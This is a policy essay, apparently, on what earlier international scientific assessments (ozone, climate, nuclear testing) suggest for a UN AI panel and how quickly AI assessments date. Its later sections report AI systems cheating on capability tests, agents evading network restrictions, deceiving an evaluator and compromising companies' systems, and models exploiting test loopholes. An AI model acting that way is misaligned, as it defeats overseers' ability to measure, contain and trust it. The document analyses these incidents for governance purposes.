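Pielke, a political scientist who has long criticised the idea that scientific consensus produces policy, concludes that governments acted on ozone well before there was a consensus. British scientists reported the "ozone hole" over Antarctica only after the Vienna Convention was complete, and the first comprehensive international ozone assessment also came too late to influence it.

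It was in time for the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), who was the chief US negotiator, considers an accepted body of data and analysis a prerequisite for the deal. But he told the US Senate that the case for controls still rested on unproven theories. Thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, the models predicted no global loss for at least two decades at existing emissions, and most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly.

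Benedick and Pielke disagree less than they appear to. Negotiators can share an account of what scientists know, including how unsure they are, without agreeing that the danger is real. Such an account would have helped in Montreal, where some delegations relied on industry for their facts. Benedick recalls that the Americans came across a European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. But the shared account did not settle how much risk to accept, and governments decided that themselves.

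Industry had its own reasons to accept limits. A coalition of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs endorsed international controls in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations opened. Benedick attributes this to the growing scientific consensus, while Pielke emphasises substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, which had roughly a quarter of the world market, had identified a replacement for one of its main CFCs by 1976 and patented a way to make it by 1980. The head of the DuPont division later described "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". A company in that position could expect limits to hurt its rivals more than itself.

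The substitutes were not ready for sale, however, and Benedick says the protocol's targets were at first beyond the best available technology. Both accounts can be right, since a company can patent a substitute long before it builds a factory to make it. Companies would not build the factories without limits on the existing chemicals, and governments might not have agreed to those limits if they had thought substitutes impossible.

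American law added to the pressure. Since 1977 the US Environmental Protection Agency had been able to regulate any substance that it reasonably expected to harm the ozone layer, and in 1978 the United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans. American companies could therefore expect more rules at home, which gave them a reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors. The general public seems to have had little influence. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, cites the UN history as showing that few news stories on ozone appeared in the United States, China, the UK and the Soviet Union between 1977 and 1985.

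### Ozone: what assessment achieved after the limits

The best historical evidence for adopting binding rules before assessment comes from the years after the Montreal Protocol. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, by environmental policy scholar Edward Parson in Issues in Science and Technology, compares attempts before and after the protocol to find out how far the world could cut CFCs.

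Two serious studies in 1979 estimated how far the United States could cut its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The Rand Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that the maximum was 25% at any price. A National Academy of Sciences committee put it at 50%. Both studies depended on industry for information, and both supported the industry's view that cuts would be difficult and expensive. Advocates of cuts did not know enough about refrigeration or solvents to prove otherwise. Parson thinks this is normal, because the people who best understand the alternatives work for the companies that would face the rules, and those companies have no reason to lend their best engineers to a regulator.

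The Montreal Protocol gave companies that used CFCs a reason to take part in expert assessments. According to *Assessment Panels*, the UN Environment Programme started the protocol's own expert panels in 1988, and the parties approved them at their first meeting in 1989. The technology panel split into small groups, one for each main use of the chemicals. Most of its members came from companies that bought CFCs. Until 1990 it excluded the companies that made them, because negotiators remembered their obstruction. The users joined because they had to halve their consumption and expected tighter limits soon. In the working groups they could solve the problem together, with protection from antitrust law, and they learned things of commercial value.

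The panel had to keep these companies from promoting their own products, so it grouped experts with similar knowledge but different interests. A firm selling one solvent would face questions from a firm selling another and from a customer who would have to pay for either. The panel repeatedly found that countries could cut ozone-depleting chemicals faster and further than people had believed, and Parson judges that it was usually right or a little too cautious. Within 15 years the world had reduced these chemicals by 95%.

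This comes close to a before-and-after test, because experts took up much the same question about the same chemicals both times, but the science had also changed. In March 1988 an international panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the populated northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were to blame. DuPont announced later that month that it would stop making them. But Parson also found that the technology panel's groups did weak work whenever participants thought they could block further controls, which suggests that the threat of limits made a difference.

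Governments tightened the protocol several times, beginning in 1990, and extended it from eight chemicals to more than 90. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, credits the scientific assessments, which it helps to produce, with guiding these decisions. *International Environmental Negotiations* (Parson 1997), a review of three books on the subject, includes an explanation that gives the assessments less credit. One contributor, the lawyer Patrick Szell, thought the tightening owed much to bargaining tactics. Governments that wanted strict controls pushed for rapid action whenever public concern was high, and the measures stayed in place when concern faded. These governments could also open with extreme demands, then settle for less and still tighten the rules, whereas their opponents could ask for nothing better than the status quo.

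Szell's account explains well why the limits never loosened, but not how negotiators knew which uses of CFCs industry could give up by which date. They needed the panel for that.

If AI is similar, developers will probably give vague or pessimistic answers when an assessment body without rules to back it asks which safeguards are practical. The answers might be much better once developers have to meet a safety requirement and want help doing so cheaply.

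### Why the United States wanted a climate panel

The IPCC owes its form largely to a disagreement inside the US government.

In October 1985, scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, agreed that the first half of the 21st century could bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, had just seen governments sign the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and wanted a similar treaty for climate. He helped set up a six-member advisory group in 1986 and wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging action. The group achieved little. It did not have to report to any government, and one member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle".

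US agencies could not agree on a reply to Tolba. Agrawala, who interviewed several of the people involved, reconstructs what each agency wanted. The Department of Energy complained that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. It was also running its own climate assessment, which competed with the international one for the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and action would be expensive, so further study would give it more time. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a convention and thought official participation could first resolve the scientific disputes. All of them could accept an assessment by governments, so the United States proposed one.

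US officials also wanted control. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, thinks the United States probably preferred an intergovernmental body because it would have more influence there over any decision to act. US officials were also determined that Tolba should not run climate policy as he had run ozone. Benedick, who recommended a formal climate panel in the summer of 1987, remembers that officials who usually opposed environmental measures supported the idea because they hoped governments would gain more control over the science. Environmental groups opposed it for the same reason.

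Some of the IPCC's founders wanted to delay a treaty and others wanted to prepare one, which is a reason to be cautious about judging the UN Panel by the motives of the governments that voted for it.

The case also shows how easily even participants can mistake sequence for cause. Agrawala points out that the World Meteorological Organization's executive council asked for an intergovernmental assessment in June 1987, before that year's workshops at Villach and Bellagio and before a large conference in Toronto in June 1988. Yet Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist who took part in the workshops, wrote that their report led to the Toronto conference's recommendations, which in turn gave impetus to the creation of the IPCC.

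### From the IPCC to Kyoto and Paris

The IPCC first met in November 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990. Negotiations on a convention opened in February 1991, and governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired most of the talks, told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC.

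Agrawala trusts Ripert's judgement because Ripert was not a scientist and France had no great stake in the matter. But Ripert had chaired an IPCC committee, so he was not a complete outsider. He reasoned that working on the reports had taught many officials about the problem and made them readier to negotiate. Attendance at the IPCC's plenary meetings fits this. Fourteen countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, came to the first meeting, 48 came in 1990 and 98 came in 1995.

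Ripert also valued the IPCC's early work towards a treaty, which the UN Panel may not do. Hughes explains in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* that the IPCC's original mandate included identifying "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". One of its three working groups, under an American chair, discussed what a treaty might contain. The United States reportedly used the chair to argue that there was no urgency. But Skodvin thinks the arrangement helped because governments had nowhere else to begin negotiating, and Ripert thought it saved the later talks from starting from nothing. The IPCC was therefore partly a negotiating body during the two years when it did most to start a treaty. Brazil and Mexico distrusted this small circle and got the UN General Assembly to take over the negotiations in 1990, and only after that was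 the IPCC the purely scientific adviser that people now want to copy for AI.

Other factors pushed governments towards a convention. In a review of research on climate governance, Allan describes an account that credits a small group of activist scientists, general alarm about the environment after the discovery of the ozone hole, and the North American heat wave of 1988. The convention was also fairly easy to sign because it set no binding caps on countries' emissions.

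The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set the first binding caps on emissions, two years after the IPCC had found "a discernible human influence on climate". The chief American negotiator, Tim Wirth, treated that finding as a reason to commit to a legally binding treaty. But before the protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any deal that harmed the economy or exempted developing countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The protocol entered into force only in 2005, and the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* calls it a "modest first attempt" to limit emissions.

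Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country must submit an emissions target and report on its progress, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to meet it. By then the IPCC had completed five assessments, and its scientists had become more certain with each one that people were warming the planet. Yet Paris was less strict than the Kyoto Protocol, so better assessment does not reliably lead to stronger obligations. Governments gave up Kyoto's binding caps largely so that the United States and China would both take part.

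Agrawala anticipated this shortly before Kyoto, suggesting that outcomes may depend more on where powerful governments stand, and on the economic strength of the lobbies against a deal, than on how good the assessments are. Cutting carbon dioxide affected the energy supply of whole economies, rather than one branch of the chemical industry as cutting CFCs had.

The IPCC may have been most useful in less visible ways. It worked with the OECD to develop the methods developed countries use to count and report their emissions under the convention, so governments at least measure the same thing. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues note in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that delegates at the climate talks don't usually dispute a summary their governments have approved. But negotiators could not always get the IPCC's help when they needed it, because a full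 assessment takes years. In 1994 the chairman of the talks, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, complained publicly that the IPCC had helped create the convention and now would not feed it. The IPCC later began producing short technical papers in about six months, much as the UN Panel does with its thematic briefs.

It did less well at assessing how to cut emissions. Parson describes its early reports on this as broad and diffuse, with hardly any industry experts involved. No company then faced a limit on greenhouse gases that would have given it a good reason to send experts.

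### Nuclear testing

The UN General Assembly created a scientific committee on atomic radiation in December 1955, after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India and others were calling for an end to tests. Historians have argued that the United States and Britain supported the committee partly to deflect those calls by saying that experts were studying the question. The committee is probably the clearest precedent for the fear that governments will use a panel as an excuse for delay.

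The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation was meant to head off a ban on nuclear tests, but it did not prevent one. Its first report, in 1958, gave governments on both sides of the Cold War a common set of figures for radiation from fallout and warned that even small doses might do harm. Later that year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing for almost three years. In 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

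The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation was probably not the main cause of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Campaigners had made fallout a public scandal before the committee's first report appeared, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had made both superpowers eager to reduce tensions. The treaty's scope also depended more on detection than on health. Each side could detect most above-ground tests from outside the other's territory. Underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests out.

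A second body, the Group of Scientific Experts, worked on that remaining problem. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976, and its members were seismologists and other specialists appointed by governments. Although there was no ban on underground tests to verify, they designed a system for sharing seismic data between countries and ran worldwide trials of it in 1984 and 1991, and again from 1995.

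The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. The end of the Cold War made it possible. The experts had not caused it, since for most of those 20 years they made technical progress while governments moved no closer to a ban. But once governments wanted a ban, they negotiated one in under three years, partly because they did not also have to design the monitoring. The treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. The monitoring network operates anyway and has detected each of North Korea's announced tests.

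The seismologists' work on detecting nuclear tests may be a more useful precedent for AI than the IPCC, because they developed and tried out verification methods before there was a treaty to verify. If they had waited for a treaty, negotiators in the 1990s would have faced the same argument about undetectable tests that prevented a full test ban in 1963. An AI body could develop ways to measure training runs or compare safety tests without knowing whether states would ever agree to use them. But agreement might take a long time, and AI changes much faster than the physics of earthquakes, so the methods could become outdated.

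### Treaties that came before the panel

Governments have sometimes signed a treaty before creating an assessment body. They signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992 and set up IPBES, the biodiversity panel, 20 years later, after missing one set of targets for slowing the loss of species. In 2019 IPBES estimated that about a million species were at risk of extinction, and in 2022 governments agreed to aim to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. That target is not binding, and neither the treaty nor the panel has so far produced a binding limit for biodiversity.

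For chemicals, an early treaty did produce limits. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 banned or restricted 12 long-lived pollutants, including the pesticide DDT, more than two decades before governments agreed on a general scientific panel for chemicals, waste and pollution in June 2025. But the convention has always had expert advice. Its own review committee evaluates further substances, and governments have since added more than 20. This resembles the ozone arrangement, in which experts answered a specific question set by the treaty. The new panel is mainly meant to examine problems outside the existing treaties.

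A treaty with no assessor can fail badly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The convention has no inspectors, and states share information voluntarily. The Soviet Union joined and went on developing biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method, partly because it might reveal companies' proprietary information. AI developers would probably raise the same objection.

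### How long the first limits took

The table shows the number of years from the creation of each assessment body to the adoption of the first binding limit. For the last two problems, the treaty came before the assessment body.

| Problem | Assessment body | First binding limit | Years between | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain in Europe | OECD study, 1972; EMEP, 1977 | Sulphur protocol, 1985 | 13 from the study; 8 from EMEP | 1987 |
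| Ozone layer | UN coordinating committee, 1977 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 10 | 1989 |
| Climate change | IPCC, 1988 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 9 | 2005 |
| Nuclear tests, except underground | UN radiation committee, 1955 | Partial test ban, 1963 | 8 | 1963 |
| All nuclear tests | Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 | Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 20 | Not in force |
| Biodiversity | IPBES, 2012 | None | Convention came 20 years before the panel | – |
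| Chemicals | General panel, agreed in 2025 | Stockholm Convention, 2001 | Limit came 24 years before the panel | 2004 |

Where the assessment body came first, states took between 8 and 20 years to adopt a first binding limit. If AI followed the same pattern from the creation of the UN Panel in 2025, states would adopt a first limit between 2033 and 2045, and it might take effect some years later. People who expect dangerous systems within a few years would consider even 2033 much too late.

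These intervals are uncertain because they depend on which event one counts from. For ozone, 13 years passed between the first scientific warning and the Montreal Protocol, but only about two between the first comprehensive assessment and the protocol. If one counts from 2023, when the UK commissioned the International AI Safety Report, the range for AI would begin in 2031. A treaty also need not take eight years. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months, once the main producers had dropped their opposition.

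### Inferring cause from order

Suppose governments face 20 international problems and are seriously worried about ten of them. They set up panels for eight of the worrying problems and two of the others. They sign treaties on half of the worrying problems with panels, half of the worrying problems without, and none of the others. Four of the ten problems with panels then get a treaty, compared with one of the ten without. Panels have no effect in this example, but they appear to make a treaty four times as likely because worry leads to both panels and treaties. Panels might seem even more effective to someone who studied only the five treaties, since four of them deal with problems that had a panel.

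Most of the cases above have this second weakness, because people remember panels that came before famous treaties. Other assessments did not lead to treaties. The UN's food and agriculture agency has surveyed the world's forests since the 1940s, but governments still failed to agree on a forest treaty in 1992. In 1946, experts advised the US government on how to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies of what followed. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan based on their advice, apparently because it expected the plan to preserve American dominance. According to one study in the review, the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other.

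With so few cases, several explanations usually fit each one. Mitchell (1995), in *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*, turned this problem into a classroom exercise. Students got a timeline of the ozone negotiations with the dates removed and had to predict when the talks would succeed, using theories about scientific knowledge, the media, and the power of states, industry and campaigners. Removing the dates makes the test demanding, because anyone who knows that the Montreal Protocol came in 1987 can make almost any of those theories fit.

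Better evidence comes from the steps between assessment and treaty, such as officials changing their minds or negotiators writing provisions they could not have written without the experts. By that standard, assessment has a fair record. Experts established that sulphur crosses borders, taught officials about climate change, told the parties to the Montreal Protocol what they could phase out and when, and gave the test-ban negotiators a working system. The evidence that assessment made unwilling governments accept a first binding limit is much weaker. Even in the ozone case, the strongest of these, American companies had other reasons to accept a limit, because they had a patent they could exploit and feared domestic rules.

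Parson's review also includes the political scientist William Zartman's warning that scientific progress would make environmental negotiations harder. He argued that countries become more polarised and begin to obstruct earlier as they see their interests more clearly. Kolstad and Ulph found the same effect in some of their models. The history of climate talks gives it some support, since the oil-exporting states and the fossil fuel lobby fought hardest once they understood what acting on the findings would cost them.

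AI has fewer of the advantages that helped the ozone negotiators. Developers have no substitute to sell in place of frontier models, and the governments most in favour of binding rules do not host the leading companies. In 1987 the United States was a leading CFC producer and the main advocate of strict limits, but it now opposes even the AI panel. Its position could change, as West Germany's position on acid rain did within a few years, but that shift came when Germans thought their own forests were dying.

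Some AI obligations, however, would be easy for developers to meet. Reporting incidents or documenting safety tests is more like giving up CFCs in spray cans, which was easy, than giving up fossil fuels. If the older cases are any guide, states are more likely to start with such duties than with a limit on how capable a model may be. A weak first step could still help, because the Montreal Protocol's partial limit was enough to get industry's engineers involved.

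## How fast an AI assessment goes out of date

The scientists who advised governments on acid rain and the ozone layer studied problems that changed over years or decades. A lake that was acidic when they sampled it was still acidic when diplomats met to discuss it. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so an accurate report on those models can mislead a minister who reads it a year later. How much this matters depends on how old the evidence is when governments use it and which findings they use.

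### How old the evidence is when governments decide

Every assessment has an evidence cut-off, after which the writers add no new findings. They then need time to check, edit and publish the text, and governments need time to read it and decide. If a panel publishes two months after its cut-off and governments decide ten months later, they are relying on evidence that is at least a year old.

To convert age into an amount of change, one needs a measure of progress. Researchers often use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a study which found that time horizons on certain software tasks double every four to seven months. If the doubling is steady, the growth since the cut-off is:

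growth = 2^(age ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every seven months, it doubles about 1.7 times in a year (12 ÷ 7) and grows by a factor of 3.3. If it doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year and grows by a factor of 8. A government relying on year-old evidence would therefore be picturing systems that handle tasks between a third and an eighth as long as current systems can.

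| Age of evidence | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6 years | about 1,200 times | about 260,000 times |

The last row covers six years, roughly the length of an IPCC cycle. It is not a forecast, because shortages of chips, energy or money would probably interrupt such growth. If growth did continue, task length would rise from two hours to more than one person's working year at the slower rate, and to about 260 working years at the faster one. Even so, the row shows that a panel on the IPCC's timetable would be describing models that people had long stopped using.

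Actual AI assessments have been much quicker. The writing period for the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) ended on 5 December 2024, and the report came out in January, before a summit in Paris in February. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used evidence published before December 2025 and was finished in time for the New Delhi summit in February. The UN Panel's preliminary report included figures through May 2026 and, according to the United Nations transcript of the launch, came out a week before the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. At each meeting, the newest evidence was no more than about three months old, so time horizons would have grown by a factor of at most 1.7 since the cut-off.

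This is respectable, but it depends on the organisers having timed each report for a meeting. Governments that use the same report later get older evidence. Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* reports that the Panel's first thematic brief, published in September 2026, should feed into the Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Even if the brief included evidence up to the day of publication, its newest evidence would be eight months old by the Dialogue, long enough for growth of 2.2 to 4 times.

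A panel can keep its evidence current far better by issuing a short update just before governments decide than by writing its main report faster. Suppose again that the panel takes two months to publish and governments take ten more to decide. If the panel halves its writing time, the evidence is 11 months old at the decision instead of 12, and growth since the cut-off falls from between 3.3 and 8 times to between 3 and 6.7 times. With an update whose cut-off is two months before the decision, growth falls to between 1.2 and 1.4 times. But the panel has to know when the decision will come, and since treaty talks can last for years, one update would rarely be enough.

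### Why the measure itself is unreliable

The formula measures change in one capability, and growth in that capability does not make earlier findings false. If a panel finds that attackers can hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in documents the agents read, that finding may still hold when agents can complete tasks eight times as long. Those agents are also not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

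How large the change appears also depends on the scale. The UN Panel printed the time-horizon graph next to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests into a single score. Leading models gained about 8 points a year on the index until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. Both graphs show progress speeding up. But the time-horizon graph shows a year's progress as a multiple, while the index shows it as points added, so an official who saw only one of them might get quite a different impression of how out of date last year's report was.

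Estimates of the doubling time also keep changing. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, revised its time-horizon figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), using a new set of tasks. The revised doubling time was about 196 days over the whole period studied and 131 days from 2023 onwards, compared with 165 days for the later period on the older tasks. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which implies a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, as companies use up the easy gains from one method of training.

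METR is also running out of tasks hard enough. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so METR could not measure the model's horizon precisely.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The model's time horizon was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those attempts. The larger figure is about 25 times the smaller. That is 4.6 doublings, which would normally take between one and a half and nearly three years. METR doubted that the model was far ahead of its rivals, so the higher figure is probably misleading.

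In this case the uncertainty about a new model was greater than the change an annual report would miss. Even if a panel had published the result the next morning, it could not have told governments whether the model could do a day's work or several weeks' work. Faster publication helps only when the measurement is good, and measurements are currently worst for the most capable models, which matter most to governments.

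### What happened to the findings of recent reports

The first full International AI Safety Report was partly out of date when it appeared. After writing ended in December 2024, OpenAI shared early test results for its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest programming and reasoning tests. One was an abstract reasoning test that Bengio, the report's chair, had until recently thought was out of reach. He added a note warning that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

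The formula, which assumes smooth growth, would have given growth of only 1.2 to 1.4 times over those two months, hardly enough to seem worth a special note. But progress often comes in jumps when a company announces a new model, so a short delay can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on what companies announce during it.

The second edition contains more statements that readers can check, and some of them were overtaken within months:

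| What Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 | What was known by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best systems succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours | METR had measured at least 16 hours for one model |
| Experts' median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, was 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | The best score was 88% in the UN Panel's July report and 94% by September |
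| AI cannot solve mathematics problems that need novel insight | AI had solved a famous open problem |
| The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months | The UN Panel gave a range of four to seven months |
| Current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control | AI agents had escaped from OpenAI's tests into another company's systems |
| Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests | Still true, with more evidence |

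Some of the evidence was older than the cut-off suggests. A cut-off is only the latest date at which a finding can enter a report, and many findings come from papers about models that were no longer new when researchers tested them. By the time the report came out, METR had measured a time horizon of about five hours for a newer model, more than twice the figure in the text. In July, the UN Panel also used old evidence when it repeated a finding from the February report that AI agents beat human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but do worse on eight-hour tasks. The members warned that models had improved since then, so the result was "a floor, not a ceiling". A similar warning would be useful on more old results.

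The FrontierMath forecast went out of date fastest. Within a few months of the report's publication, AI passed the score that experts had expected for 2030. The two reports describe the set of problems slightly differently, but the gap between the scores is too wide for this to matter much. The 94% figure comes from the writer Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The rise from 88% to 94% halved the share of problems that the best model got wrong. Soon the score will stop changing while models go on improving, so the test will no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

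The finding on loss of control is harder to judge. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's training and tests between May and July bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of two companies' systems. But Bengio and colleagues had defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and people stopped these agents. The earlier finding may still be correct, though a minister who remembered only that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control would have been unprepared for these incidents.

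The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also used a broader definition of loss of control in September, covering any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Anyone comparing the two documents might think the danger had grown more in seven months than it had. Assessment bodies can avoid this by keeping their definitions fixed or saying when they change them.

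Findings about the weaknesses of testing have stayed current much longer. In February, Bengio and colleagues warned that models may have seen the test questions during training, that good test results often don't predict performance in real use, and that models were finding loopholes. The UN Panel's members confirmed these problems in July. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol and the agents' attempt to deceive an OpenAI evaluator then provided new examples.

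Explanations of why AI was improving have also held up. In his note of January 2025, Bengio suggested that models might overcome some of their limits if developers let them use more computing power on each problem, and models that work this way had become mainstream a year later. He also wanted more research on whether developers' use of AI would speed up AI development. By July 2026, according to the UN Panel, developers were reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code. The test scores in Bengio's note are now mostly of historical interest.

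Gaps in the evidence probably last longest. For instance, economists may need years to answer the Panel's open question about AI's effect on whole economies. A single good study could close a smaller gap suddenly, but in most fields researchers need time to collect the data.

A finding can also last because it rules out very little. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically. Almost no outcome could prove this wrong, and a government would struggle to plan around it. A panel that worried too much about going out of date might fill its whole report with findings like this.

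The pattern is fairly encouraging for treaty negotiators. A duty to report incidents, or a rule that companies may not rely on a single test, can rest on findings about how AI systems fail, and those findings change slowly. Out-of-date assessments are a much bigger problem for a treaty that limits what models can do, because its negotiators need to know what current models can do and how reliably anyone can measure it.

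### Annual reports, updates and briefs

A yearly report is much better than a six-yearly one, but it is still out of date for most of the year. If the writers need two months after the cut-off, the evidence is two months old at publication and 14 months old just before the next report appears. By then time horizons would have grown by a factor of 4 to 11. Publishing every six months would reduce that factor to between 2.2 and 4, but the writers would have to do much of the work twice as often and reviewers would have to read twice as many drafts.

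The International AI Safety Report's October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered only capabilities and their implications for risk. This narrow scope made it possible to correct the most outdated parts without revising the whole report.

The updates also appear to have had fewer outside comments. The October update lists five experts who gave feedback, while the full edition four months later lists 48 civil society and industry organisations and dozens of individuals as reviewers. Giving up some review for speed is reasonable in a short text about recent test results, but it would be harder to defend for a finding about jobs or human rights, where people outside the writing team may know things that AI researchers do not.

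The UN Panel published its first thematic brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident the brief examines. The members could work that quickly partly because others had already investigated the incident. According to the Panel's page on the brief, the members drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. Without these sources, a small group with no power to investigate would have had little to assess.

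A brief about an incident also ages differently from a report on the state of AI. The agents' actions in July will not change, although people may learn more about them. The Panel plans for this by posting corrected versions at the same web address and listing the earlier ones, which seems better than leaving mistakes in place until the next annual report. But two delegations could then quote different versions of the same finding, so each version needs a date, and diplomats need to get used to citing it.

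Bengio's note on o3 was faster than any of these formats. He wrote about a page within weeks of OpenAI's announcement. But the note was his own, not the work of the 96 experts, and he had to rely on early results from the company that was about to sell the model. He acknowledged that there was no public information about what o3 could do outside tests. Faster assessments usually have to depend more on what the developer has just announced, because nobody else has had time to check it.

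This suggests using a chair's note to warn readers that something has changed, a brief to explain an incident after it has been investigated, and the annual report to work out how the new evidence fits with the old. Problems are more likely if governments treat all three as equally reliable, which they may do when every document carries the same body's name.

### Findings that allow for change

Writers can also make a report last longer by giving its findings a date and a rate of change. "AI agents can complete half-hour tasks" starts to mislead as soon as a better model appears. If the writers say instead that agents could complete half-hour tasks in late 2025 and that this length was doubling every four to seven months, a reader a year later can work out that agents can probably now complete tasks of about one and a half to four hours.

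That range is wide, but it is much closer to the truth than half an hour, and it depends on the trend continuing. In February, Bengio and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months to estimate that AI would complete software projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028, at a success rate of 80%. Getting from half an hour to eight hours takes four doublings, which is 28 months at their rate but 16 months if the doubling time is four months. A government that planned around the slower trend could be a year late. Writers should give both rates and say what would make them abandon the trend.

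They also need to state the success rate. In the same report, the best systems completed tasks of just over two hours at a 50% success rate, but only 25-minute tasks at 80%. That difference is about fivefold, roughly what nine to sixteen months of progress would produce, so overlooking the success rate can mislead an official about as much as relying on last year's report.

Another approach is to state findings as conditions. A panel might conclude that if an AI system can complete month-long research projects without help, AI development could speed up sharply. That finding would stay current as models improve, and would apply once a system could complete such projects. The forecasters consulted for the February report answered one question of this kind, estimating how likely it was that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median estimate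 of 20%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in many fields, gave 8%. In scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%.

Governments could tie their own plans to conditions like these without waiting for another report. The thresholds that Morse and colleagues wanted the UN Panel to supply could be used as such conditions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the same group, suggested that risk assessments might also consider how securely a developer deploys a model, and in what setting. This would help a threshold last, since a capability that is tolerable behind good security can be alarming without it. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, António Guterres drew attention in September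 to a call for an international institution that could, among other things, bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

However, somebody has to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose states had agreed to hold an emergency meeting as soon as a model's time horizon passed 40 hours, a normal working week. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was estimated at either 11 or 270 hours, depending on how cheating was counted. States would have argued about which estimate to use, and those that did not want a meeting would have had a respectable technical reason to refuse one.

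A threshold based on several kinds of evidence would be less fragile. States could agree to meet if any two of three things happened, for instance a test result, a serious incident, and a warning from a developer. But they would have to negotiate more definitions beforehand, and the threshold would do little good if all three kinds of evidence came from the company that had most to lose from the meeting.

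Forecasts with probabilities show how uncertain the experts are, unlike a list of what AI can and cannot do. They also make the experts' mistakes easier to see. The best FrontierMath score passed the median forecast for 2030 about four years early, which showed readers that the experts had underestimated progress in mathematics and gave them reason to treat the other forecasts with more caution. A statement like "AI still struggles with advanced mathematics" is harder to prove wrong, because people can argue about what counts as struggling.

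Still, one failed forecast proves little by itself, because experts should expect progress to outpace their median forecast half the time. The size of the miss is more worrying. Readers could judge it better if the summary also gave the score that the experts thought had only a 10% chance of being reached by each date. If results keep exceeding that score, the experts are underestimating how fast AI improves, and governments should plan for faster progress than the forecasts suggest.

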